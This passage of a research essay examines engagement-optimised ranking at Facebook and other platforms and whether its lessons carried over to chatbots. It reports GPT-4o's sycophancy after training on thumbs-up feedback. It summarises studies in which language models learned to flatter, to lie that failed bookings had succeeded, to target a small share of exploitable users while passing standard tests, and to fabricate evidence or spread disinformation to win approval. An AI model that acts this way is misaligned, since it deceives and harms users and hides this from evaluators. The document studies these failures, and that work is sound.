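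In April 2019 a data scientist at Facebook proposed limiting reshared posts once they reached people who were neither friends nor followers of the original author. Colleagues later focused on "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions), a part of the ranking formula that raised a post's score if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In early tests, reducing this bonus for posts about civic matters and health reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those two topics in the spring of 2020.

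Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Mark Zuckerberg to extend the change to other topics. According to her memo of April 2020, he was open to testing it, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the score that the formula maximised. If angry comments and reshares contributed to that score, a change that removed them would lower it even if the change worked as intended. An undated internal Facebook plan for "at-risk countries" proposed removing the bonus from all posts in those countries, because the company's software often failed to recognise civic posts there. The plan described the effects on misinformation as "proven", but staff would still check how the change affected MSI and sessions, the number of times people open the app.

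In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. It did so partly in response to user surveys and to criticism of its role before the riot at the US Capitol that January. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of the feed's ranking, said that for sensitive topics the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop at which two other platforms said they also ranked civic and health posts differently from other posts.

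Facebook therefore did give up some engagement, which a strict version of the power objection wouldn't predict. But staff had already tested the method by the spring of 2020, and the wider change came after public criticism had grown. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) followed 40 news organisations and 21 other pages, and found that reactions to news posts fell by 78% over those years while reactions to the other pages rose. Meta ended the policy in 2025, and reactions to news increased again. Reducing all news is also a cruder remedy than the one Stepanov had proposed, since it affects careful reporting as well as divisive posts, although low-quality sources lost the most.

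### Objections other than lost engagement

Facebook's executives had turned down or weakened other proposals before 2020, and engagement was not the only reason. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes a task force called Common Ground, which worked on polarisation in 2017 and 2018. It proposed recommending a wider range of groups than people would normally come across. Facebook had reason to examine its recommendations. According to a 2016 presentation, they accounted for 64% of all joins to extremist groups, though some of those people might have found the groups anyway. The team warned that several of its proposals were "antigrowth" and would require Facebook to take a moral position.

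A separate proposal, Sparing Sharing, would have reduced the influence of the most active users. Under the engagement formula, someone who interacted with 1,500 posts had far more influence on what others saw than someone who interacted with 15. The most active accounts were also much more partisan than average. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, worried about the proposal's effect on publishers with enthusiastic followers. People briefed on the decision said that Zuckerberg approved the change but cut its weighting by 80% and asked staff not to bring him anything like it again.

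Kaplan's team also considered how each proposal would affect conservatives. More far-right than far-left publishers used the tactics that staff wanted to limit, so even a neutral rule against clickbait reduced the reach of conservative posts more than liberal ones. Major ranking changes needed approval from the policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments as well as engineering managers. Kaplan said he was trying to bring rigour to the process, and a former marketing director said the process restrained engineers who might let their politics influence the product. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had championed Sparing Sharing, left in frustration at executives' narrow focus on American politics. He said such changes had the opposite partisan effect in other countries.

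These disputes support the power objection's claim that ranking is a political choice, but they complicate its account of motives. A company that expects politicians to retaliate may reject a change that wouldn't reduce engagement. Neither a better measure of user value nor a business model less dependent on advertising would remove that fear.

### The "bad for the world" classifier

The best test of the adoption prediction came in 2020, when Facebook had measured both what users disapproved of and how acting on it affected their use of the app. Staff surveyed users about whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and found that posts with a large audience were more likely to be rated bad. They then trained a model to predict these ratings and ranked posts lower if users were expected to call them bad. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and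 Frenkel, 2020) reports that the first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people also opened the app less often. An internal summary called the results good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions", which was why the team tried something else.

The second version lowered the scores of more posts, but by less. Suppose an objectionable post scores 1.0 and a harmless one 0.6. Halving the objectionable post's score puts the harmless post on top, while cutting it by a fifth, to 0.8, leaves the order unchanged. The second version left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first, but it reduced neither sessions nor time spent, and Facebook approved it.

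Facebook's decision closely matches the power objection's prediction. The company used the measure only up to the point where people began to open the app less often. A spokesman said that Facebook never made a change to the feed solely because of its effect on time spent, but that effect could still have been decisive. The match should be treated with caution because the size of the drop in sessions isn't public, and it may have been larger than the "some cost" that Vendrov and Nixon's side had in mind. People who open an app less often may also have lost something they enjoyed, so the drop may have hurt users as well as the company.

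Days after the November 2020 election, Zuckerberg also agreed to give more weight to scores for the quality of news publishers. Large mainstream outlets became more visible and highly partisan pages less so. At a staff meeting, employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay, but executives said they had always meant the change to be temporary.

### When restraint paid

Analytics at Meta's *Notifications* (2023) describes an experiment in which Facebook sent some users only a few notifications. Usage fell at first, but the data scientists suspected that satisfied users would eventually come back more, so they kept the experiment running for a year. Usage gradually recovered, and by the end these users were using Facebook more than the others. Meta (2022) reported that Instagram had also substantially reduced its notifications without a decline in engagement, by sending them mainly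 where they affected what users did.

Cunningham and colleagues found the same pattern in ranking. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, mainly terms that demoted clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. YouTube demoted videos that its models classed as trashy or tabloid-style, and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

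Platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one to two weeks, but a company that judged YouTube's change after two or three weeks would have dropped it. *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reports that a single platform may run thousands of short tests a year, but most platforms run none longer than a business quarter. Employees' targets, and sometimes their bonuses, depend on engagement. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, told Hendrix for *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (2024) that it is hard to persuade someone to accept worse figures now for a benefit two years away.

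This evidence fits Vendrov and Nixon's prediction better. Companies kept these changes once they knew the changes increased usage, and publishing such results may help smaller platforms that can't afford two-year experiments. Jonathan Stray, Iyer's co-author, said in the same interview that companies keep their findings from one another and that academics can't run the experiments themselves. But the missing findings concern whether people keep using the platform. A company that learns to wait two years for usage to rise still has usage as its goal, and the wait won't teach it anything about harm to people who enjoy what they see.

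### A feed ranked by chosen values

Outside researchers have built rankings with goals other than engagement. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let people decide which values their X feeds should favour by giving each value a weight between −1 and 1. They used the same 19 basic values as Epstein and colleagues' study of X. GPT-4o, a language model, rated how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. The software multiplied each rating by the user's weight for that value and added the results. Engagement ranking combines predicted actions in the same way, but with weights set by the company. If a user gives caring a weight of 1, tradition −0.5 and every other value 0, a post rated 6 for caring and 2 for tradition scores 6 − 1 = 5.

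The researchers first tested whether people could notice the difference. In March 2025, 141 American users saw pairs of feeds made from their own posts, one in X's order and one sorted by a single value that they had rated highly in a questionnaire. They picked out the feed sorted by that value in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. In July, 250 users set the weights on the values themselves with sliders. They recognised their feed 72.6% of the time if they had changed one slider and 61.5% of the time if they had changed several.

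Forty-seven of these users could adjust all 19 sliders. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared 188 of those users' feeds with X's order using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that also runs from −1 to 1. The average was 0.06, which means that, ignoring ties, two posts picked at random would be in the same order in both feeds about 53% of the time.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. A near-zero correlation with the users' choices is not enough to support that conclusion, because alphabetical order would produce one too. All the posts also came from X's ranked "For You" feed, so the comparison misses any match between users' values and the posts X had already selected. The study better supports the finding that a company could use existing technology to offer a feed based on the values users choose. The participants used this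 feed only briefly, so nobody knows whether longer use would have made them more satisfied or less likely to return. Vendrov and Nixon could fairly say that the method hasn't yet passed their threshold, because its developers have shown that it is practical but not that it is profitable.

### What platforms can't measure

The Netflix engineer who answered Vendrov and Nixon doubted that anyone had a measure for platforms to adopt. The engineer wrote that people would certainly prefer Netflix's recommendations to random ones, so the system was already aligned in that basic sense. The engineer also asked whether people's true preference would be to go without Netflix if more of them cancelled their subscriptions when it recommended what they say they want. Another reader proposed a minimal standard, that a recommender is aligned if the user is better off because it exists. Some systems might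 fail even this standard, since the same reader had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations. But the standard can't help an engineer choose between two rankings that are both better than none.

Platforms do have partial measures. Five of the seven represented at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop already asked users about individual posts and trained models to predict the answers. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual answers. If predictions and answers both followed bell curves, the model would pick the post a user rated higher out of two about 56% of the time. Even so, when Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey to its ranking of political posts, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

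It is much harder to measure whether people are better off overall. Changes to ranking usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. By the usual statistical standards, a test needs about 6,300 survey answers in each group to detect an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 to detect one of 0.01. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 formula and found no difference in general well-being between people who had it and a group that had kept the old ranking for six months. At the workshop, one platform advised that "a narrow scope works". It is possible to reduce unwanted contact between teenagers and strangers, for example, but difficult to make teenagers happier in general. A company can therefore plead ignorance about well-being more convincingly than about a specific harm that its own surveys have found.

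In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan thinks lost revenue explains only part of why platforms haven't done more. If an app's recommendations are dull, or leave people feeling bad after a couple of hours, an ordinary A/B test will show that fewer of them return. If people realise after six months that the app has done them no good, the company needs a six-month test, which is usually too slow. But someone may enjoy the app and leave because of reports that it damages democracy. Narayanan calls that kind of harm impossible to measure by experiment "even in theory", because everyone lives in the same democracy, so people with the old ranking and people with the new one would be equally likely to leave.

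This is a strong argument that better experiments wouldn't be enough, even for a well-intentioned company. But Facebook may still have known enough to act. It had its data scientists' memos, the testimony of political parties and the finding that reshared posts contained more misinformation. Managers routinely make decisions on such evidence, and Facebook based its 2018 formula partly on judgement.

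Narayanan also blames two beliefs that he finds among engineers. One is that a platform should stay neutral between kinds of content, except content that breaks or nearly breaks its rules. The other is that the algorithm knows best, and that if users really wanted something different, it would show up in the data. Even the "bad for the world" model relied on surveyed users to decide what was bad. With so few ways to steer the system, its designers can easily cause new problems. When Facebook cut the weight of reshares in 2020, it left the weight of comments high. Narayanan suspects that this rewarded posts written to start arguments, though he had no internal documents to confirm it.

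Few people use the controls they already have, which is a further problem for Vendrov and Nixon's hope that users would tell the system what they want. On most platforms, at most a few per cent of people use any control other than choosing whom to follow. The Netflix engineer thought this was because each app is a tiny part of a person's day and people don't want to work at improving it. Defaults matter far more. According to a 2021 Meta document quoted in a lawsuit by the state of Massachusetts, only 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to switch the setting on, but 35% left the numbers hidden when the app hid them by default.

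Low use of controls is partly due to their design, which companies decide. One platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold through measures such as prompts and more visible buttons. Facebook put a small X on each post to let users dismiss it with one tap, then trained a model on those dismissals. Using the model in the ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10%.

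### Advertising, subscriptions and owners

If advertising is the reason for ranking by engagement, companies funded by subscriptions should have better feeds. The Netflix engineer argued that Netflix has a reason to maximise subscriptions rather than viewing, so its interests should match its users' unless people spend money on things they don't really want. The Knight-Georgetown Institute likewise finds the most promising experiments on platforms that don't rely on ordinary advertising. Two of its examples are LinkedIn and the dating app Hinge, which sell advertisements but also need some users to keep paying for help finding a better job or a lasting relationship. But a general social feed has no purpose as clear or as easy to check as theirs. The examples also don't show that the business model caused the better design.

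Subscriptions may suit social media less well. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, studied 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension. For some of them, the extension cut the number of advertisements they saw by 82%, but they spent only 6% more time on the site. In simulations based on these results, advertising brought in at least as much profit as subscriptions and left users better off, because people are much more sensitive to a fee than to advertisements. The comparison holds the quality of the content constant, so it can't test the claim, made by critics of engagement ranking, that advertising makes the content worse.

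The experiment also suggests how much an advertising company would have to give up for a better feed. Advertisements made up about 13% of what users saw in their Facebook feeds. If a better ranking reduced the time people spend there by 1%, the company could show the same total number of advertisements by raising their share to about 13.15%. The experiment suggests that the extra advertisements would reduce users' time by only about another 0.1%. This calculation is rough because the researchers removed advertisements rather than adding them. A company may also fear that people who visit less will eventually leave. But the calculation suggests that advertising doesn't force a company to reject every change that slightly reduces engagement.

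Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, put more of the blame on weak competition. People stay on a large platform because others are there, even if they would prefer a different design, so the owner can design for advertisers without losing many users. Rivals that also sell advertising have the same incentives. Cooper and Arnao compare the platforms' feeds to a party host who refills the crisps whenever a guest finishes them, although the guest had meant to eat better.

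TikTok is a problem for this argument because it broke into the market as a newcomer. Cooper and Arnao answer that it won by predicting engagement more effectively, and that YouTube and Instagram then copied it. Their reply is good, but it weakens the case for competition as a remedy. More companies competing for the same advertising money could become better at holding people's attention. Competition would help more if users could choose who ranks the posts they see without leaving the network their friends use. Cooper and Arnao want policies that support this, and on Bluesky, a smaller network, users can already choose rankings made by independent developers.

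A change of owner doesn't necessarily change the objective. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and took it private, which freed it from shareholders' quarterly expectations. The company has since changed its ranking weights many times, but it still ranks posts by predicted reactions. In 2024, an American law required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to give up control of the app's American business or face a ban. The law was meant to end Chinese control, and it didn't specify what a new owner's ranking should maximise. Replacing the owner changes who controls a feed, but it doesn't by itself give users a say.

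### Pressure from outside

Maximilian Kasy would rely on people who can put pressure on a company's profits, and Facebook's record partly supports him. The company extended its change to political posts after public criticism. But pressure has also worked against reform. Eli Pariser, who runs a project on healthier online spaces and had spoken to Facebook officials about polarisation, told Horwitz and Seetharaman that the company went through a sincere period of soul-searching after the 2016 election. That period began to end in March 2018, when the company admitted that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on tens of millions of users. Pariser said staff concluded that the media would hate them whatever they did. That September, managers told the feed's staff that priorities were moving "away from societal good to individual value".

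Laws and lawsuits can attach a more predictable cost to engagement. A large enough fine would make the company in the earlier example, which cares about its community only a fraction w as much as about revenue, behave as if w were higher. Dozens of American states, including Massachusetts, sued Meta in October 2023 over features that they said kept young people on its apps and harmed their mental health. Such cases also make internal research public, as happened with the figures on hidden like counts.

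Legislators have concentrated on defaults for minors. In 2024 New York and California passed laws restricting feeds personalised from users' data for people under 18 unless a parent consents. People rarely change their settings, so a legal default should affect many more teenagers than an optional control would. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their systems pose to society and to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. An optional feed will probably reach few people, since research on Twitter in 2022 found that between 1 and 10% of users had opted out of its ranked feed. The European Commission opened formal proceedings under the act against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta that May, partly over whether their designs encourage addictive use.

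Regulation can also change a company's business model without changing its ranking. Meta introduced a paid, ad-free version in Europe under another law, the Digital Markets Act. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues simulated a similar choice, about 17% of users picked the subscription, and overall profits and benefits to users hardly changed.

### Whether alignment researchers helped regulation

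Critics of the alignment framing fear that it diverts attention from law to engineering. *Better Feeds*, a guide for policymakers and designers that the Knight-Georgetown Institute published in March 2025, is evidence that this has not happened to at least one group of researchers. The guide has 16 authors (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), including Narayanan, Iyer and Stray. Stray works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and had earlier written with Vendrov and Nixon about aligning recommenders.

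The guide goes well beyond voluntary research and would require platforms to publish the data and weights behind their rankings, along with the measures they use to assess long-term value to users and to judge the teams that design recommenders. Platforms would also have to keep some users on an unchanged version for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and submit to an independent audit. These rules address the obstacles that delayed good changes at Facebook and YouTube, including short tests and staff targets tied to engagement. The institute has since produced a toolkit of legislative components that lawmakers can combine into bills.

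The guide could weaken support for a ban on personalised feeds for minors. It describes the choice between today's feeds and chronological ones as false, and recommends personalised feeds designed for long-term value. A company could quote that in arguing against a ban. But the guide would also require platforms to give minors a feed designed for their long-term value by default, or a non-personalised one if the platform knows too little about what that value is. A company could not honestly use the argument until it had changed its feed to follow this rule.

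The guide does less about who decides what counts as value. Platforms would choose their own measures, although they would have to disclose them. The required year-long experiments would also miss the harm that Narayanan thinks no experiment on users can measure. The guide partly makes up for this by calling for platforms to measure and publish the total harm to at-risk groups, and to release samples of the public posts that spread furthest. Journalists and researchers could then look for harm in what a platform spreads, even if comparing its users would not reveal it.

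## Whether lessons from recommenders carried over to language models

Rohin Shah argued in 2021 that little of the work on recommenders would help with aligning advanced AI. His prediction can now be checked against evidence, because more than a billion people use chatbots built on large language models and developers have published accounts of some of their failures. Feeds could have provided a warning that proved apt, techniques that engineers reused, or evidence of what commercial pressure does to such products. Stuart Russell's argument depends only on the warning, while Vendrov and Nixon's also depends on the techniques, because they wanted safety researchers to practise on feeds.

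### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Three days later the company began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to flatter or agree with users because its training rewarded approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

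OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that rate each response on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included other changes, such as one to how the model used its memory of each user. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

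An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight t, the candid reply totals 0.8 + 0.4t and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.9t, so the flattering reply scores higher once t is above 0.4. Training then makes flattery more common, even though the candid reply still scores higher on the main signal. Facebook's choice of a weight for reshares worked the same way.

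OpenAI's tests missed the model's sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test liked the new model, but the test relied on users' reactions and behavior, as feeds do. An overly agreeable model can do well on all the measures it used, which were thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Other automated tests also looked good, though none of those OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

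According to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a version of ChatGPT labelled "HH" won OpenAI's A/B tests because people came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic, but managers approved it to prioritise engagement.

The new reward signal can't explain all of the sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders received an influx of puzzling emails in March, before the update, from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. OpenAI later returned to the March version, which had sycophancy problems of its own. The company said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and it didn't publish a test of the thumbs signal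 by itself.

Even so, the episode closely fits the warning from feeds. OpenAI trained a model on a measure of users' immediate reactions, checked it with similar measures, and got flattery it hadn't wanted. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. Facebook had similarly named "long-term value" as its objective. Both remedies have the same weakness, since some people may be satisfied with flattery for a long time.

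OpenAI knew about the danger but still didn't avoid it. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had called algorithmic feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs", and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy. But the company had no test for sycophancy and no rule for stopping a launch over a bad result. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

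### Training on simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown in simulation how much worse training on user feedback could get. The paper continued earlier research on preference shift in recommenders. Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan had both worked on the 2022 study in which a long-horizon recommender manipulated simulated users, which the new paper cites as a precedent.

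The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the ones with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the updated model. They chose four settings where they expected trouble.

| Setting | Exchanges per conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
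|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 1 | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage the wish |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |
| Help with a booking that fails | 2 | Apparent success | Lie that it had worked, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | 2 | A user who had tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although it could first arise only through random variation in the model's replies. It also appeared in larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters.

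In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from background information and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when only 2% of users were gameable. At that rate, a model that gives everyone good advice pleases 98 users in 100, and it can please the other two by making an exception for them. The exception is also hard to find, because someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a gameable user.

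Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after this training. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the data, improved the model's results on such tests but left it almost as harmful in the therapy setting. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model went from lying that failed bookings had succeeded to the subtler tactic of asking whether the user really wanted to travel.

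The results support only part of what Russell feared from feeds. In the therapy and political settings, the model exploited wishes that users already had. It gained by first changing what someone did only in the advice setting, a setup that Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. When they trained over longer conversations of up to ten steps, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, though the training was unstable and a better method might give another result. Rewarding immediate approval was enough to produce severe harm in simulation, without a system that planned to change its users over time.

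The simulated users were also much easier to exploit than most people would be. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of such people is enough for a model to learn to exploit them. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how many real users would reward harmful advice. The GPT-4o episode suggests that training on user approval pushes real models in the same direction, though less far.

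Shah could fairly point out that researchers didn't need recommender systems to discover this problem. By 2023, about two years before GPT-4o's update, they had documented sycophancy by studying language models directly, and had some evidence that training on human feedback contributed to it. Experience with recommender systems did make the warning more vivid and supply some of the concepts.

### Models that compete for an audience

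In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over audiences of 20 simulated people. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and learned from the versions the audience preferred. In the social media task, each post described a real news article, so a judge model could check whether the post added false information.

The result that attracted the most attention came from the model Qwen. After training, its posts won 57.5% of comparisons with posts by the original version, and disinformation rose by 188.6%, although the underlying rates are less dramatic.

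| Posts containing disinformation | Before training | Trained on preferred posts | Also trained on the audience's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Llama's posts also became more popular, but they contained less disinformation. Competing for attention therefore didn't always make a model less truthful, even in the setting most like a feed. The other measures, such as misrepresentation in sales pitches and populist language in campaigns, rose for both models, though some increases were small. In a separate test, human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches 56.2% of the time, so the training had made its pitches more appealing to people.

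Rewarding a language model for changing minds has stronger effects. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of criminal trials in London between 1674 and 1913. A language model acted as prosecutor and was rewarded for how much it raised a simulated juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made fabricated claims easy to identify. When the juror began at a 10% probability of guilt, training increased the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main models. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

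The reward did not require lying, because logical arguments were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but it did not distinguish arguments from fabrications. Some of the fabrications were not deliberate. When Wei and colleagues asked models about particular fabricated claims, versions from later stages of training were worse than earlier ones at recognising that the claims were false. The best remedy combined instructions about acceptable persuasion, some honest examples and a penalty for misconduct. Training a model to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest.

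Evidence about chatbots in public use is harder to interpret. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) summarises research in which chatbots endorsed users' views much more often than other people did. When commenters on an online forum about personal disputes said the person asking was at fault, the models tended to sympathise with that person instead. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models optimised for well-being, calls this predictable because a model learns to treat emotional support and endorsement as the same thing if the people who label its training data reward affirmation.

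But some of what researchers count as sycophancy may be politeness. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, rewrote people's moral advice to sound more receptive to the other person's view, without changing its conclusions. The rewritten advice was rated more socially sycophantic under a standard classification. A chatbot that says "I can see why you felt that way" before it disagrees could receive the same rating. This makes general estimates of chatbot sycophancy less reliable, though it doesn't cast doubt on the GPT-4o episode, where the model endorsed bad ideas.

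### Which techniques moved

Meta has applied methods from feeds to chatbots quite directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement, which Meta measured by how regularly people used the characters and how much they used them when they did. Neither measure shows whether anyone was better off. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved engagement, by up to 8.8% on the first measure and 19.4% on the second.

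Facebook's feed uses predictions of how likely a user is to like, comment on or reshare a post. For the chatbot characters, Meta's engineers trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart or give a thumbs up. They combined some of these predictions with a model of which replies paid reviewers found more engaging. They also limited each character to 3% of the training conversations, much as X limits how often one author appears in a feed.

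The engineers then found that optimising directly for predicted user behaviour was unsafe. People often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the character thanked them or said good night, so the model that predicted thumbs up scored flattery highly. Nie and colleagues compare this to ChatGPT's sycophancy. Users also rarely rewarded clarifying questions, which made long answers look better. Meta ended up using two of the predictions, whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs up, but only to help choose good training examples.

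One version failed in a way that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would predict. The reward model trained on user conversations rated the new version's replies higher 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, but people used the characters 2.9% less. The team has since treated a rate above 65% as a warning. This is a sensible defence against over-optimising a proxy, but the proxy here stood in for engagement, so the safeguard protected engagement. As people who raise the power objection would expect, methods developed for alignment will work for whatever goal a company chooses.

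*KARMA* (2026) uses social media engagement to align a language model. It trains a second model to predict how much engagement a comment will receive in an online discussion, then uses the prediction as a reward for the language model. The aim is to teach relevance and tone without costly human labels. Russell used the same kind of signal as an example of misalignment, and the paper itself warns that engagement can reflect the biases of a platform or its users.

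In both cases, developers adopted ways of predicting and increasing engagement. Vendrov and Nixon had hoped instead that methods for making feeds serve people's considered values would later help to align more general systems. Neither Meta's work nor *KARMA* is an example of that. The training of both YouTube's recommender and Meta's characters corrects for differences between the model that produced the training data and the one being trained, but this is a general statistical tool that either team could have found elsewhere. In the opposite direction, many recent recommenders use training methods from language models.

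### Usage targets and advertising

The lesson about institutions has carried over more clearly. According to The Decoder's summary, daily and weekly return rates became ChatGPT's main measures of success under Nick Turley, who runs the product. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the company aimed to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. It had also brought back a warmer tone that users missed. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway, or how many a less agreeable model would have prevented.

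All of this happened before ChatGPT carried advertisements. Investors' expectations and competition for users were enough to make user return rates a target, which counts against the idea that a company funded by subscriptions will avoid the incentives behind recommender feeds. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, found that many users believed sycophancy was a deliberate business decision to keep people engaged. It quotes one who compared sycophancy to the features of social networking sites. These comments are evidence of users' distrust, but not of what the company intended.

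OpenAI introduced advertising in February 2026, and by the end of August its advertising revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The same post describes advertising as a main part of the business, alongside subscriptions and sales to companies and developers. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers then grew from 20,000 to more than 100,000 by October. Over a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so the August rate comes to less than a dollar per user a year, and advertising may not yet have much influence over how OpenAI designs the model. But OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced larger visual advertisements and more tools for measuring their effects, which suggests that the company wants this income to grow.

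The software that chooses ChatGPT's ads resembles the software behind a feed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that the software turns the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries, retrieves possible matches, and has a language model nominate candidates. An auction follows, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). A separate system writes the replies. OpenAI says that ads don't influence answers and that it checks conversations to help keep ads away from emotionally vulnerable people (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026).

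This separation guards against answers that favour a sponsor, but not against the incentive critics see in feeds, which is to keep people using the product. Facebook also inserts advertisements after ranking the posts, and it still has a reason to keep people scrolling because they then see more advertisements. A chatbot company can likewise show more advertisements if people return more often. The incentive may still be weaker for a chatbot, because someone who asks which software to buy is valuable to an advertiser after one message. A company could earn more from useful conversations about purchases than from long, aimless ones.

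OpenAI changed its procedures after the GPT-4o episode. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. In September 2026 it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Facebook's managers, by contrast, had mostly weakened or delayed changes that reduced engagement. One decision doesn't show that OpenAI will always put safety first, and it may also have had a commercial motive, since a model that oversteps its instructions may be a bad product. Still, the company had learned from its own failure a lesson it could have learned earlier from the history of feeds.

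Shah, who now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, offers a different explanation of why companies are slow to make changes. In an interview recorded in December 2025, he told Robert Wiblin that outsiders should think of AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile. A model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly make it worse at meeting another. A company can therefore make only a few such changes at a time, and outsiders do best if they explain exactly what to do and why it won't hurt anything else. On this view, Vendrov and Nixon were right that a well-developed method helps, but it also has to place almost no burden on the company.

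### What a feed could not have taught

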